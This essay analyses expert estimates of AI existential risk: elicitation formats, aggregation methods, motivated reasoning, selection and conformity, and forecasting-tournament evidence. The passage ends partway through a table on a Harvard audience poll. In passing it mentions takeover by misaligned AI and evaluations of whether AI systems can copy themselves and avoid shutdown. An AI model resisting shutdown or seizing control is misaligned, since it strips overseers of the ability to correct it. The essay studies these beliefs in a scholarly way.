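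Her point about rounding is convincing for people who have a definite tiny number in mind, but less so for people who have no number in mind and base their answer on the scale. The similar answers from people who have thought more about AI are better evidence, although some of them may have thought about it because they were worried. The experiment also involved the public, and AI researchers may be harder to sway.

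Format probably matters most for the lower answers. The quarter of researchers who said 25% or more in December 2024 are very unlikely to have meant one in a million. For the other answers, Karger seems right that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the tournament's numbers could be too high or too low.

### Three rounds with 272 experts

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. This is meant to get the benefits of a discussion without the social pressure of a meeting. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-round Delphi study from late 2025, in which the MIT panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

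Saeri and colleagues recruited the experts through four channels. Of the 826 invitations they tracked, 163, or about one in five, led to a completed response. Many panellists are also co-authors of the paper. Its authors include AI safety researchers such as Stephen Casper and people from other fields, such as Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist who studies misinformation. The panel therefore has a broader range of expertise than the AI Impacts surveys, but it is harder to say which population it represents.

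For each of 24 risks, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. If AI developers and governments carried on as they were, the experts' average probability of a catastrophe was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers. With practical safety measures in place, the average was still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

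This layout may have raised the lower figures. People who are unsure tend to spread probability fairly evenly over the options they see, and an even split over five levels puts 20% on catastrophe. The experts didn't simply split evenly, since their averages varied from risk to risk, but a modest tendency towards an even split would be enough to keep all 24 risks above 5%.

Splitting the subject into 24 risks also makes it hard to work out what the panel thinks overall. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. The risks are not independent, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some overlap. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, could count as both a dangerous capability and a weapon. If all the risks overlapped completely, the overall chance could be as low as about 22%.

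The definition of catastrophe adds to the uncertainty because, as Saeri and colleagues note, its thresholds for deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy may not be equally bad. One expert may have been thinking of deaths and another of a financial crash. Saeri and colleagues describe the results as a summary of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies, and warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk above or below 10%.

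Anonymity stops experts from deferring to a famous colleague, but they can still see what most of the panel thinks. If they revise their answers towards the majority, they may have been persuaded by a good argument or may feel uncomfortable disagreeing. Either way, the panel's 272 judgments are no longer independent by the third round.

### Turning many answers into one

Suppose five people put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 90%. There are several reasonable ways to combine these into one number.

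The median is 5% and the mean is 23%. Another option is the *geometric mean of odds*. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so 20% becomes 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 and 90% becomes 9. Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives 0.065, which converts back to a probability of 0.065/1.065, or about 6%.

Using odds avoids an inconsistency that arises from taking the geometric mean of the probabilities themselves. That method gives a 3.9% chance of catastrophe and a 59.6% chance of avoiding it, but the two should add up to 100%.

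The methods respond very differently to extreme answers, as the table shows.

| Method | The five answers | If the lowest were one in a million | If the highest were 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 23% | 23% | 25% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6% | 1.6% | 9.6% |

Changing the most sceptical person's answer from one in a thousand to one in a million barely affects the mean, but it cuts the geometric mean of odds by almost three-quarters. A single answer of 0% would reduce the geometric mean to zero. Answers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey ranged from 0% to 100%, so anyone using this method on them first has to decide how to handle the zeros.

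The best way to combine the estimates depends on why people disagree. As with Bates's results, the mean is the right figure for a bet if one of the five has the right probability and nobody can tell which. If all five have looked at the same evidence and made errors in both directions, the geometric mean of odds is more reasonable. The median shows a typical respondent's view but not how far the other answers are from it. In the 2023 survey, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the high ones raised the mean to more than three times the median.

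The combined estimate also depends on whether the experts have seen the same evidence. Lohn imagines two experts who put the probability of catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If they have read the same papers, the combined figure should lie between their answers, and the geometric mean of odds gives 17%. If each has found separate evidence, Bayes' theorem gives 4.2%, which is lower than either answer because both experts think catastrophe is less likely than not, and two independent sets of evidence make a stronger case against it than one.

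That last calculation assumes that the experts would have said 50% before seeing any evidence. If they would have started at 1% instead, their evidence must have pointed towards catastrophe, because it raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, and combining both experts' evidence gives 81%. The same two opinions can therefore support 4%, 17% or 81%, depending on assumptions that surveys rarely cover.

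### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

Lohn uses two extra questions to get one number for the evidence that a catastrophe will happen and another for the evidence that it will not. The difference between their sum and 1 is the expert's ignorance. Lohn draws on a branch of mathematics called Dempster–Shafer theory, in which the first number is called *belief* and 1 minus the second is called *plausibility*.

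Lohn gives the example of a die with one star, two blanks and three unknown faces. The evidence for a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6 and the ignorance is 3/6. Belief in a star is therefore 1/6, and its plausibility is 1 − 2/6 = 4/6. Lohn calculates the probability from the seen faces alone, dividing the evidence for a star by all the evidence, which gives (1/6)/(3/6) = 1/3.

Unlike an ordinary probability, a belief of 1/6 in a star does not imply a belief of 5/6 in a blank. If a witness who is reliable 80% of the time accuses someone of murder, the other 20% means only that the witness may have nothing useful to say, and is not evidence of innocence.

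Lohn applies this to the two groups at 0.1% and 25%. He shows that they could have the same belief in catastrophe even though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250.

| Group | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

In this version, both groups think there is almost no evidence that a catastrophe will happen. The sceptics think there is a lot of evidence that it won't, while the concerned group thinks hardly anyone knows either way. The groups would do better to argue about the evidence against catastrophe, but a reader couldn't tell that by comparing 0.1% with 25%.

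The three numbers also show how easily a probability might change. If the concerned group found a little reassuring evidence that raised its evidence against from 0.15% to 1%, its probability would fall from 25% to about 5%. The same evidence would barely change the probability of a group that had no ignorance and reached 25% from 25% evidence for and 75% against. A government would probably want to know which kind of 25% it had been given before acting on it.

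Lohn offers the table's figures as a mathematical possibility, not as what the groups thought. The written record suggests that their beliefs differed. The concerned group was impressed by cases in which a more intelligent species had driven a less intelligent one extinct, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to happen slowly. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps. The groups may therefore also have handled ignorance differently, but nobody asked them the question that would have shown this.

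He acknowledges that the several rules for combining experts' answers can give very different and sometimes paradoxical results, and that none is always best. If his experts at 15% and 20% claim no ignorance, one common rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Another treats their disagreement as ignorance and gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%. If everything the experts did not assign to catastrophe counts as ignorance, both rules give a belief of 32% and a plausibility of 100%.

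The inputs would still be judgments, and Lohn tells policymakers to be as sceptical of them as of any p(doom). He thinks they could be less accurate than ordinary probabilities, because analysts have had much more practice with those. They might instead be more accurate, if it is easier to judge how reliable experts are than whether they are right. Finding out would take many catastrophes, which he hopes will never happen. He recommends belief and plausibility mainly because they communicate uncertainty better, and he accepts that some other tool, or probability itself, may prove best.

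## Motivated reasoning, selection, conformity and honest disagreement

The critics' second premise is that motives and shared beliefs have influenced the estimates. A researcher might convince herself that p(doom) is high because that would make her work more important, or she might have taken the job because she already thought it was high. Either would raise the average p(doom) in her office, but only the first is a bias in her reasoning.

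### Wanting the right answer and wanting a particular one

*Motivated reasoning* is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants for reasons other than its truth. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda reviewed the experiments on it and distinguished the goal of reaching the right answer, whatever it is (an *accuracy goal*), from the goal of reaching a particular answer (a *directional goal*).

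People usually think harder when they want to be accurate. In experiments, people who were told they would have to justify their judgments relied less on ethnic stereotypes, and an initial figure had less influence on their probability estimates. In some of these experiments, the instruction helped only if people received it before they saw the evidence.

On Kunda's account, people with a directional goal (a conclusion they want to reach) look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and if they can't find one, they accept the unwelcome conclusion. But their search is biased, because they remember the facts that help and find fault with the studies that don't, and they don't notice that a different wish would have led them to different facts.

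In 1987 Kunda gave men and women an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. According to Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000), the article linked caffeine to fibrocystic disease, which they describe as a precursor to breast cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Heavy consumption made no such difference among men, to whom the warning did not apply, or among women when the article described the risk as minor.

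A prior belief that coffee is safe doesn't explain why heavy coffee drinkers doubted the article, because male coffee drinkers presumably shared that belief and didn't resist the article.

A later experiment by William Klein and Kunda assigned the motive at random. Volunteers expected to play a history quiz with a man who would be either their partner or their opponent, and all saw him get a perfect score on sample questions. Those who expected a partner rated his history ability higher than those who expected an opponent did. The second group also thought that luck mattered more and that the average student was better at history, which made his score less impressive. But a perfect score is hard to explain away, so even they rated him above average.

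The evidence about AI extinction is ambiguous enough that someone who wants a high or a low estimate can find respectable reasons for it.

### Other routes to the same number

People can also treat evidence unequally without wanting any particular answer. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Both groups were more critical of the methods in the study that contradicted their view.

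Some of this could be perfectly reasonable. Suppose such studies get the right answer 75% of the time, and a reader who is 80% sure that executions don't deter crime reads one that says they do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this study is wrong is

(0.80 × 0.25) / (0.80 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.75) = 0.57

For a reader who was 80% sure that executions deter crime, the chance is only 8%. Both readers use the same rule, and they can differ in how much they trust the study even if neither has a motive. But if they consider the two studies equally reliable, reading both should leave their beliefs unchanged. The volunteers' beliefs instead moved further apart, which is harder to explain by starting beliefs alone.

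*Selection* can raise a group's average risk estimate without changing anyone's mind. Imagine 1,000 computer science students, of whom 100 put the risk from AI at 20% and 900 put it at 1%, for an average of 2.9%. If half of the worried students and one in twenty of the others go into AI safety, the new field has 50 people at 20% and 45 at 1%. Its average is 11%, nearly four times that of all the students. The worried students may still be right, but the field's average is weak evidence of how persuasive its arguments are.

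*Conformity* is moving one's stated view towards that of one's group without new evidence about the question. *Signalling* is stating a risk estimate to show which side one is on.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see if it were right |
|---|---|
| Motivated reasoning | People with the same information and starting views reach different answers when they have different things at stake |
| Selection | Members already held their views before they joined |
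| Conformity | Views change after people join, and answers cluster once members can see one another's |
| Signalling | People give different numbers in public and in private |
| Financial interest | Numbers change when the money does, for example after someone sells their shares |
| Honest disagreement | People can name the assumptions they disagree about, and their answers converge when they suppose the same ones |

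Some of these signs are ambiguous. If a student's p(doom) rises from 1% to 15% during a year in an AI safety group, she may have deferred to her friends, or she may have read good arguments that were new to her. To separate the two, someone would have to give the same reading to students outside the group. Financial interest can also work through any of the other processes. An employee with shares might sincerely find the arguments against AI risk more convincing, or might tell the press that the risk is lower than he privately believes.

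### Why would anyone want a high p(doom)?

Hardly anyone wants AI to kill everyone, so wishful thinking should push risk estimates down. Kunda describes a 1951 experiment in which children guessed whether they would draw a picture card from a pack. More of them expected a picture when pictures won a point than when pictures lost one, although they knew how many pictures each pack contained.

Someone can dread an event and still have a motive to believe it will happen. In two experiments from the 1960s, people who had put a lot of effort into preparing for a test, or expected to, thought it more likely that they would have to take it than people who made little effort did. Without the test, the effort would have been wasted. Someone who has given up a well-paid career and spent ten years trying to prevent an AI catastrophe is in a similar position. She doesn't want the catastrophe, but she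 has a motive to believe the risk is real, because otherwise her work would have been unnecessary.

One of those experiments also suggests that the bias may not show up in the percentages. Effort changed people's predictions for themselves on a six-point scale, but not the percentage they gave for people in their situation generally. Kunda suggests that wishes may affect what a percentage seems to mean. This could easily happen with P(doom), since people can disagree about whether a given figure is high or low. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only 15%.

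The wish to belong is another possible motive. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the field is concentrated in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where some researchers work with, live with and date almost only people in the field. A researcher in that position who decided that the risk was 0.01% might lose friends as well as face professional disagreement.

She might also lose her funding. Government agencies pay for little of this research, so most of the organizations depend on donors who worry about advanced AI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given over $205 million to such work since January 2024. (It is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.) Depending on these donors gives grantees a reason not to conclude that the risk is negligible. It is less clear why donors would reward an estimate of 50% over one of 5%,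 since either is high enough to justify the grant.

AI companies may want publicity for powerful products. According to Transformer, the companies' leaders warn that AI could be catastrophic, then present themselves as the responsible people who must build it before someone worse does. Unlike the tobacco industry, which denied that its product was dangerous, AI companies can use the danger as proof of what their product can do.

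### Why someone might want a low one

The same companies also have reasons to play the danger down, since it could frighten customers, attract regulators and lower their share value. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through research papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former researcher there said that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. These are anonymous recollections, but they show why we can't tell from a company's financial stake alone which way its estimate leans.

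People who want to be free to build AI have a motive to find the case for restrictions weak, even if they own no shares. Professional pride could have a similar effect. If AI may kill everyone, then AI researchers' life's work is dangerous, much as heavy coffee drinkers' habit was dangerous if Kunda's article was right. If the researchers react as the coffee drinkers did, they will be harder to convince than equally well-informed people in other fields, especially when the claimed harm is serious.

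Some people may also reject the estimates because they dislike the community that produces them. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed work on existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Anyone who gives a low estimate only because they dislike that community commits the genetic fallacy.

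The most common of these motives is the desire for comfort. Most parents, including those with a high p(doom), would rather not believe that their children may die young.

People on both sides have so many possible motives that critics can explain any estimate after the fact, attributing a 20% risk to the need for a grant or a 0.1% risk to stock options. If critics could explain any other estimate equally well, their explanation is no evidence that a motive shaped the one a person gave. A charge of motivated reasoning needs further evidence, such as a comparison between people who know the same things but differ in the motive.

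### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for inflation

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that risk estimates are inflated, for reasons that combine several of these processes. They explain AI researchers' estimates by selection followed by conformity. They also describe a high p(doom) as a badge of identity, which is a form of signalling. They explain forecasters' estimates by selection too, and add that the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism.

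All of this is plausible, but the essay offers little data for it. It includes no survey of why people became AI researchers, no comparison of public and private p(doom)s, and no count of forecasters who are effective altruists. Narayanan and Kapoor say only that a high p(doom) "seems" to have become a signal of identity.

The organizers of the 2022 forecasting tournament reported that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that forecasts of AI risk mostly reflect what people believed when they joined the community. The lack of change fits selection better than conformity, because people giving in to group pressure should have moved towards one another. It doesn't rule out conformity, since some participants may have absorbed their group's view years before the tournament.

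Narayanan and Kapoor also think the rules for scoring forecasts encourage high answers. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, while the penalty for overestimating a rare event is very small. They conclude that someone with only a rough range in mind should report the higher end.

This argument is weaker than it looks. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10%. The answer with the best expected score is the average, about 5%, which is 50 times the low figure and half the high one. That may look inflated next to 0.1%, but it is the right probability for a bet, for the same reason as in Bates's possible worlds. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that the score rewards the average of a forecaster's range, but they object that the median may be closer to what we normally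 mean by her belief. This disagreement is about how to summarize uncertainty, and it can arise without anyone exaggerating.

One testable worry about future forecasting tournaments is that rewarding participants for predicting one another's answers might lead them to copy the last tournament's medians with small adjustments. The spread of answers would then shrink although nobody had learned anything new about AI.

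Narayanan and Kapoor leave out the reasons for underestimating the risk because they find them less persuasive and think people who use high estimates to argue for restrictions should bear the burden of proof. That choice may be reasonable in a policy debate, but finding pressures that push estimates up doesn't show that the estimates are too high unless those pressures are stronger than the ones pushing down.

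### An epistemic community

The most detailed account of how the AI safety community forms its beliefs is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed of Princeton and colleagues. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one *epistemic community*, a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

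Their main claim is that building the community and producing its knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate it with an imaginary computer science student who cares about the ethics of technology. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds forums about AI and humanity's future, and decides to make a career of reducing the danger from AI. She takes a job building language models and reads the forums' research in her spare time. The community has both taught her about the problem and influenced her choice of career.

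In this story the student is interested in ethics before she joins but forms her views on extinction afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the study to support their argument, but in their explanation for forecasters, the fear comes first. A survey asking members what they believed before joining, and when they changed their minds, would help show which order is more common.

According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), the study found close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike. The paper proposes that researchers publish their materials so that outsiders can challenge their claims, which would make the work easier to separate from the people who do it.

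Ahmed and colleagues base their account on observing the community, so it is better supported than a general suspicion of groupthink. But they set out to describe a culture, not to measure how much it changes anyone's p(doom). Most scientific fields also have shared values, jargon and friendships, and some of them produce reliable results. The study shows how conformity could spread, but we would need estimates from the same people before and after they joined to measure how much occurs.

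There is also some evidence against simple conformity. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts about how human-level AI might turn out. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewer found more opposition to it than expected and thought the field was more divided than outsiders might assume. Seventeen interviews can't show how common each view is. However, Sarma and colleagues also found disagreements within single organizations, which strong pressure to conform would not produce.

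Transformer quotes a group of researchers who take AI risk seriously but warn that colleagues who fear rogue AI may be too quick to see it in ambiguous behaviour during experiments. They compare this with research on ape language about 50 years ago, in which confirmation bias misled well-meaning scientists. Other people can check for this bias by repeating the experiment, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with the shutdown tests.

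### Do people predict AI just in time to save themselves?

The wish to live forever is one of the few motives that would push a forecast toward a specific date. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine proposed the *Maes–Garreau law*, according to which people tend to predict that a transformative technology will arrive at the latest date still within their own lifetime. If advanced AI could prevent death, a 40-year-old would want it within about 40 years and a 70-year-old within about ten. A person's age has no bearing on when AI will arrive, so if people's forecasts vary with their age, wishful thinking is a likely reason.

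Kelly named the law partly after Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, she had collected public predictions of when people would copy their minds into computers, and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn 70. The dates reportedly matched, but nobody kept the data.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested the law on a larger set of predictions. Researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) had searched the literature from 1950 onward and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a timeline for human-level AI. *AI timeline predictions*, a post about the project, notes that the institute paid for the work. The work therefore came from people with strong views about AI, but they published the data for others to check.

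Armstrong reduced each timeline to a single date. If a prediction gave a range, he took the midpoint, and if it gave a year with a 50% chance, he took that year. Phrases like "within thirty years" required a judgment call. For 55 of the predictions, Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, so they compared the predicted arrival of AI with the predictor's expected death. A gap of zero would fit the law perfectly.

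Only 12 of the 55 predictions (22%) fell within five years of the expected death in either direction. As a rough comparison, about 17% would have done so if the gaps had been spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after it. With only 55 predictions, this difference means little, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the data did not support the law.

A looser version of the claim is that people predict AI within their lifetime. Many do, but this is weak evidence of wishful thinking, because a 25-year-old who expects AI in 30 years for purely technical reasons will also expect to see it. A better test is whether older people predict that AI will come sooner. AI Impacts checked this in a later version of the data and found a correlation of −0.017 between a person's age and the predicted number of years until AI. If everyone had placed AI just before their own death, the correlation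 would have been close to −1.

Armstrong and Sotala also considered a career motive. Researchers who say that AI is about 20 years away make their work sound relevant, and nobody can prove them wrong until late in their careers. Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts can't be used to show whether this motive influenced the dates, because Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that it was based on a spreadsheet mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead. Such a similarity would count against the career explanation, since journalists and amateurs have no AI career to protect.

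Conformity seems unlikely to explain these older predictions either. A commenter in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to*, an online discussion of the paper, had the impression that predictors very rarely cited one another and that many dates were individual guesses. Forecasters now publish and compare their numbers, so this is much less true today.

The age test covers only one motive, the hope of escaping death. It found no sign that this hope shapes people's timelines, but it didn't test whether people raise their p(doom) to belong to a group or to make their work seem important. AI Impacts adds that human-level AI might not save anyone's life directly, so people could still bend predictions about copying minds into computers to fit their own lifetimes. It suggests also testing for wishful thinking by checking whether people who expect AI to be good for society expect it sooner.

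## Evidence on whether motive or community shapes the estimates

Since 2022, researchers have been investigating why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. They have paid forecasters to persuade one another, tested what AI experts know about safety research, polled an audience before and after a talk, and analyzed the arguments in hundreds of podcast interviews. Nobody designed these projects to detect motivated reasoning, but the results make some explanations for the disagreement more plausible than others.

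### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022. The median forecast for the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. Over four stages, the 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI and other threats made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them, with rewards for persuading others.

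According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. But participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give them for biological and nuclear risks. A general tendency to expect disasters would explain this, and so would belonging to a community that worries about all three. A wish to make one's own AI research look important would not, because an AI researcher gains nothing by exaggerating pandemic risk.

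About 42% of the experts said they had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that selection raises some estimates. It fits less well with what they say about forecasters, because the superforecasters, who had the best forecasting records, had few links to effective altruism and gave lower estimates. The 42% covers all the experts, not just those on AI, and it doesn't show whether people began worrying before or after they went to a meetup.

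Selection may have continued during the tournament. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement suggested that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. A simple test of this would be to compare the first forecasts of the experts who left with those of the experts who stayed.

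Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts gave lower estimates for every risk. The most worried participants may have spent too much time among people who agreed with them. Another possible explanation is that people tend to assume others think as they do. If most participants gave low estimates, those with low estimates who assumed others agreed with them would have predicted well.

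Selection may explain why few participants changed their minds, but the way the discussion was run may also have contributed. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled waiting more than a week for replies, struggling with hastily written notes, and arguing with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. The institute's next project removed most of these obstacles.

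### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried researchers

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought two opposed groups together in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The 11 members of the "concerned" group were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organizers expected to give more than 10% for an existential catastrophe. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants. The organizers picked people for their disagreement to see whether the gap would close, so its initial size means little.

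Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and the two had to summarize each other's views. The sceptics also read Holden Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

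The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive and productive would not have counted.

| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end | Range at end |
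|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The 0.1% and 25% in Lohn's example are the initial median estimates of the sceptics and the concerned group. Two months later, every member of the concerned group still gave a higher estimate than every sceptic.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments. One of these three went from 60% to 30%. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting one who corrected a typing error.

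More than half the group lowered their p(doom) estimates within two months, which is some evidence against a strong attachment to high numbers. Someone whose sense of identity depended on a high estimate would probably have found reasons to dismiss reassuring news. The evidence is weak because the group had only 11 people and the organizers had looked for people who were good at discussing their views with opponents.

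### What would have closed the gap

Participants and organizers proposed about 250 possible *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would reduce the expected gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

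That sounds tiny, but there is a mathematical reason to expect small numbers here. Suppose a worried researcher is at 25% and a sceptic is at 1%, and both think there is a 20% chance that METR will find these abilities. The researcher would go to 45% if it did and 20% if it did not, while the sceptic would go to 3% or 0.5%. The expected gap is then

0.20 × (45 − 3) + 0.80 × (20 − 0.5) = 24 points

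which is the gap they started with. Unless the two would swap places, a question can only be expected to bring them closer if they disagree about the answer in advance. The 5% therefore suggests that the two sides expected similar things by 2030, or that the answers would not have changed their minds much.

The concerned participants and the sceptics had very different long-range expectations. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop deadly goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median probability of an AI catastrophe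 that killed over 60% of people was 32% among the concerned and 1% among the sceptics, so they disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive.

The groups could name the assumptions that divided them, which is a sign of honest disagreement. But for most of the events before 2030, assuming the same outcome did not bring their estimates much closer, and the project didn't test the assumptions about later decades in the same way.

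Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to wider differences in worldview, such as the concerned group's greater trust in long theoretical arguments. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that trusting such arguments only about AI could be special pleading for a conclusion the group's members are attached to, whereas trusting them on every subject would be a general way of thinking that may or may not be sound. Another commenter replied that anyone who predicts a break with the past needs a long argument, while someone who expects continuity can point to history. That seems right, but it doesn't tell us whether the concerned group trusts long arguments as much on other subjects. The institute has said it would like to find out.

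The same discussion contains a good argument that the two sides' motives are unequal. If people who work on AI safety are right, they are among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. However, superforecasters may also be proud of resisting dramatic claims, and nobody measured either motive.

The result most relevant to community influence is that, for each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. We would expect this from people who conform, but also from people who reasonably assume that their colleagues would change their minds only if they had learned something. Rosenberg and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely and leave separating the two to future research. They also mention motivated thinking as a possible reason why thoughtful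 people argued for so long and barely converged, but their design could not test for it because all 22 participants kept the same careers, friends and reputations throughout.

### Field's survey of what experts know

Some people who worry about AI explain the disagreement more simply, by saying that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, and asked how well they knew certain ideas, including *instrumental convergence*, the claim that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew this idea well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

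The respondents least familiar with AI safety concepts were also the least worried. Of those who knew about *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. The more people knew about instrumental convergence, the less likely they were to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was only −0.23, however, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that answer.

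Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. This could well be true, since people can't be convinced by a good argument they have never heard. But causation could also run the other way. Someone who already fears AI has a reason to read about how it might go wrong, and will pick up the vocabulary by doing so.

Joining the community could also lead people both to learn safety terms and to worry about AI. Yudkowsky introduced one of the survey's four safety terms, "coherent extrapolated volition", in 2004, and familiarity with it probably reflects time spent among his readers as much as understanding of AI. Similarly, people who know many astrological terms are presumably more likely than average to believe in astrology, but that correlation isn't evidence that astrology is true.

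The correlation may reflect who was in the sample, even if knowledge has no effect on ordinary AI researchers. Safety researchers were about 9% of the respondents, and most of them came from a fellowship programme that Field was taking part in. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.6, against 3.3 for academics. If their familiarity was also about two standard deviations above everyone else's, these ten or so people could produce a correlation of about −0.24 even if knowledge and worry were unrelated among the other hundred.

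Field also ran a small experiment that could have helped to settle the direction of causation. He randomly gave respondents one of four short texts. Three warned about the dangers of advanced technology, including an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. None of the warnings changed people's views significantly more than the magazine article did. If a lack of knowledge were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should have had some effect. But each text took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could only have detected a large effect.

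The survey therefore can't distinguish learning from selection or conformity. Other evidence also suggests that knowledge doesn't fully explain the estimates. In the much larger AI Impacts survey of 2023, researchers who had thought little about the subject gave the same median as everyone else. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration spent about 80 hours on the subject without becoming noticeably more worried. They did not understand everything, though. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, their account of the concerned group's position omitted that group's first point, that survival requires many things to go right.

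### An audience at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes, and then Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, questioned him for 35 minutes and raised some counterarguments. Soares and Kestin polled the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They could match the before and after answers of 89 of the roughly 180 people who attended.

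The average estimate rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
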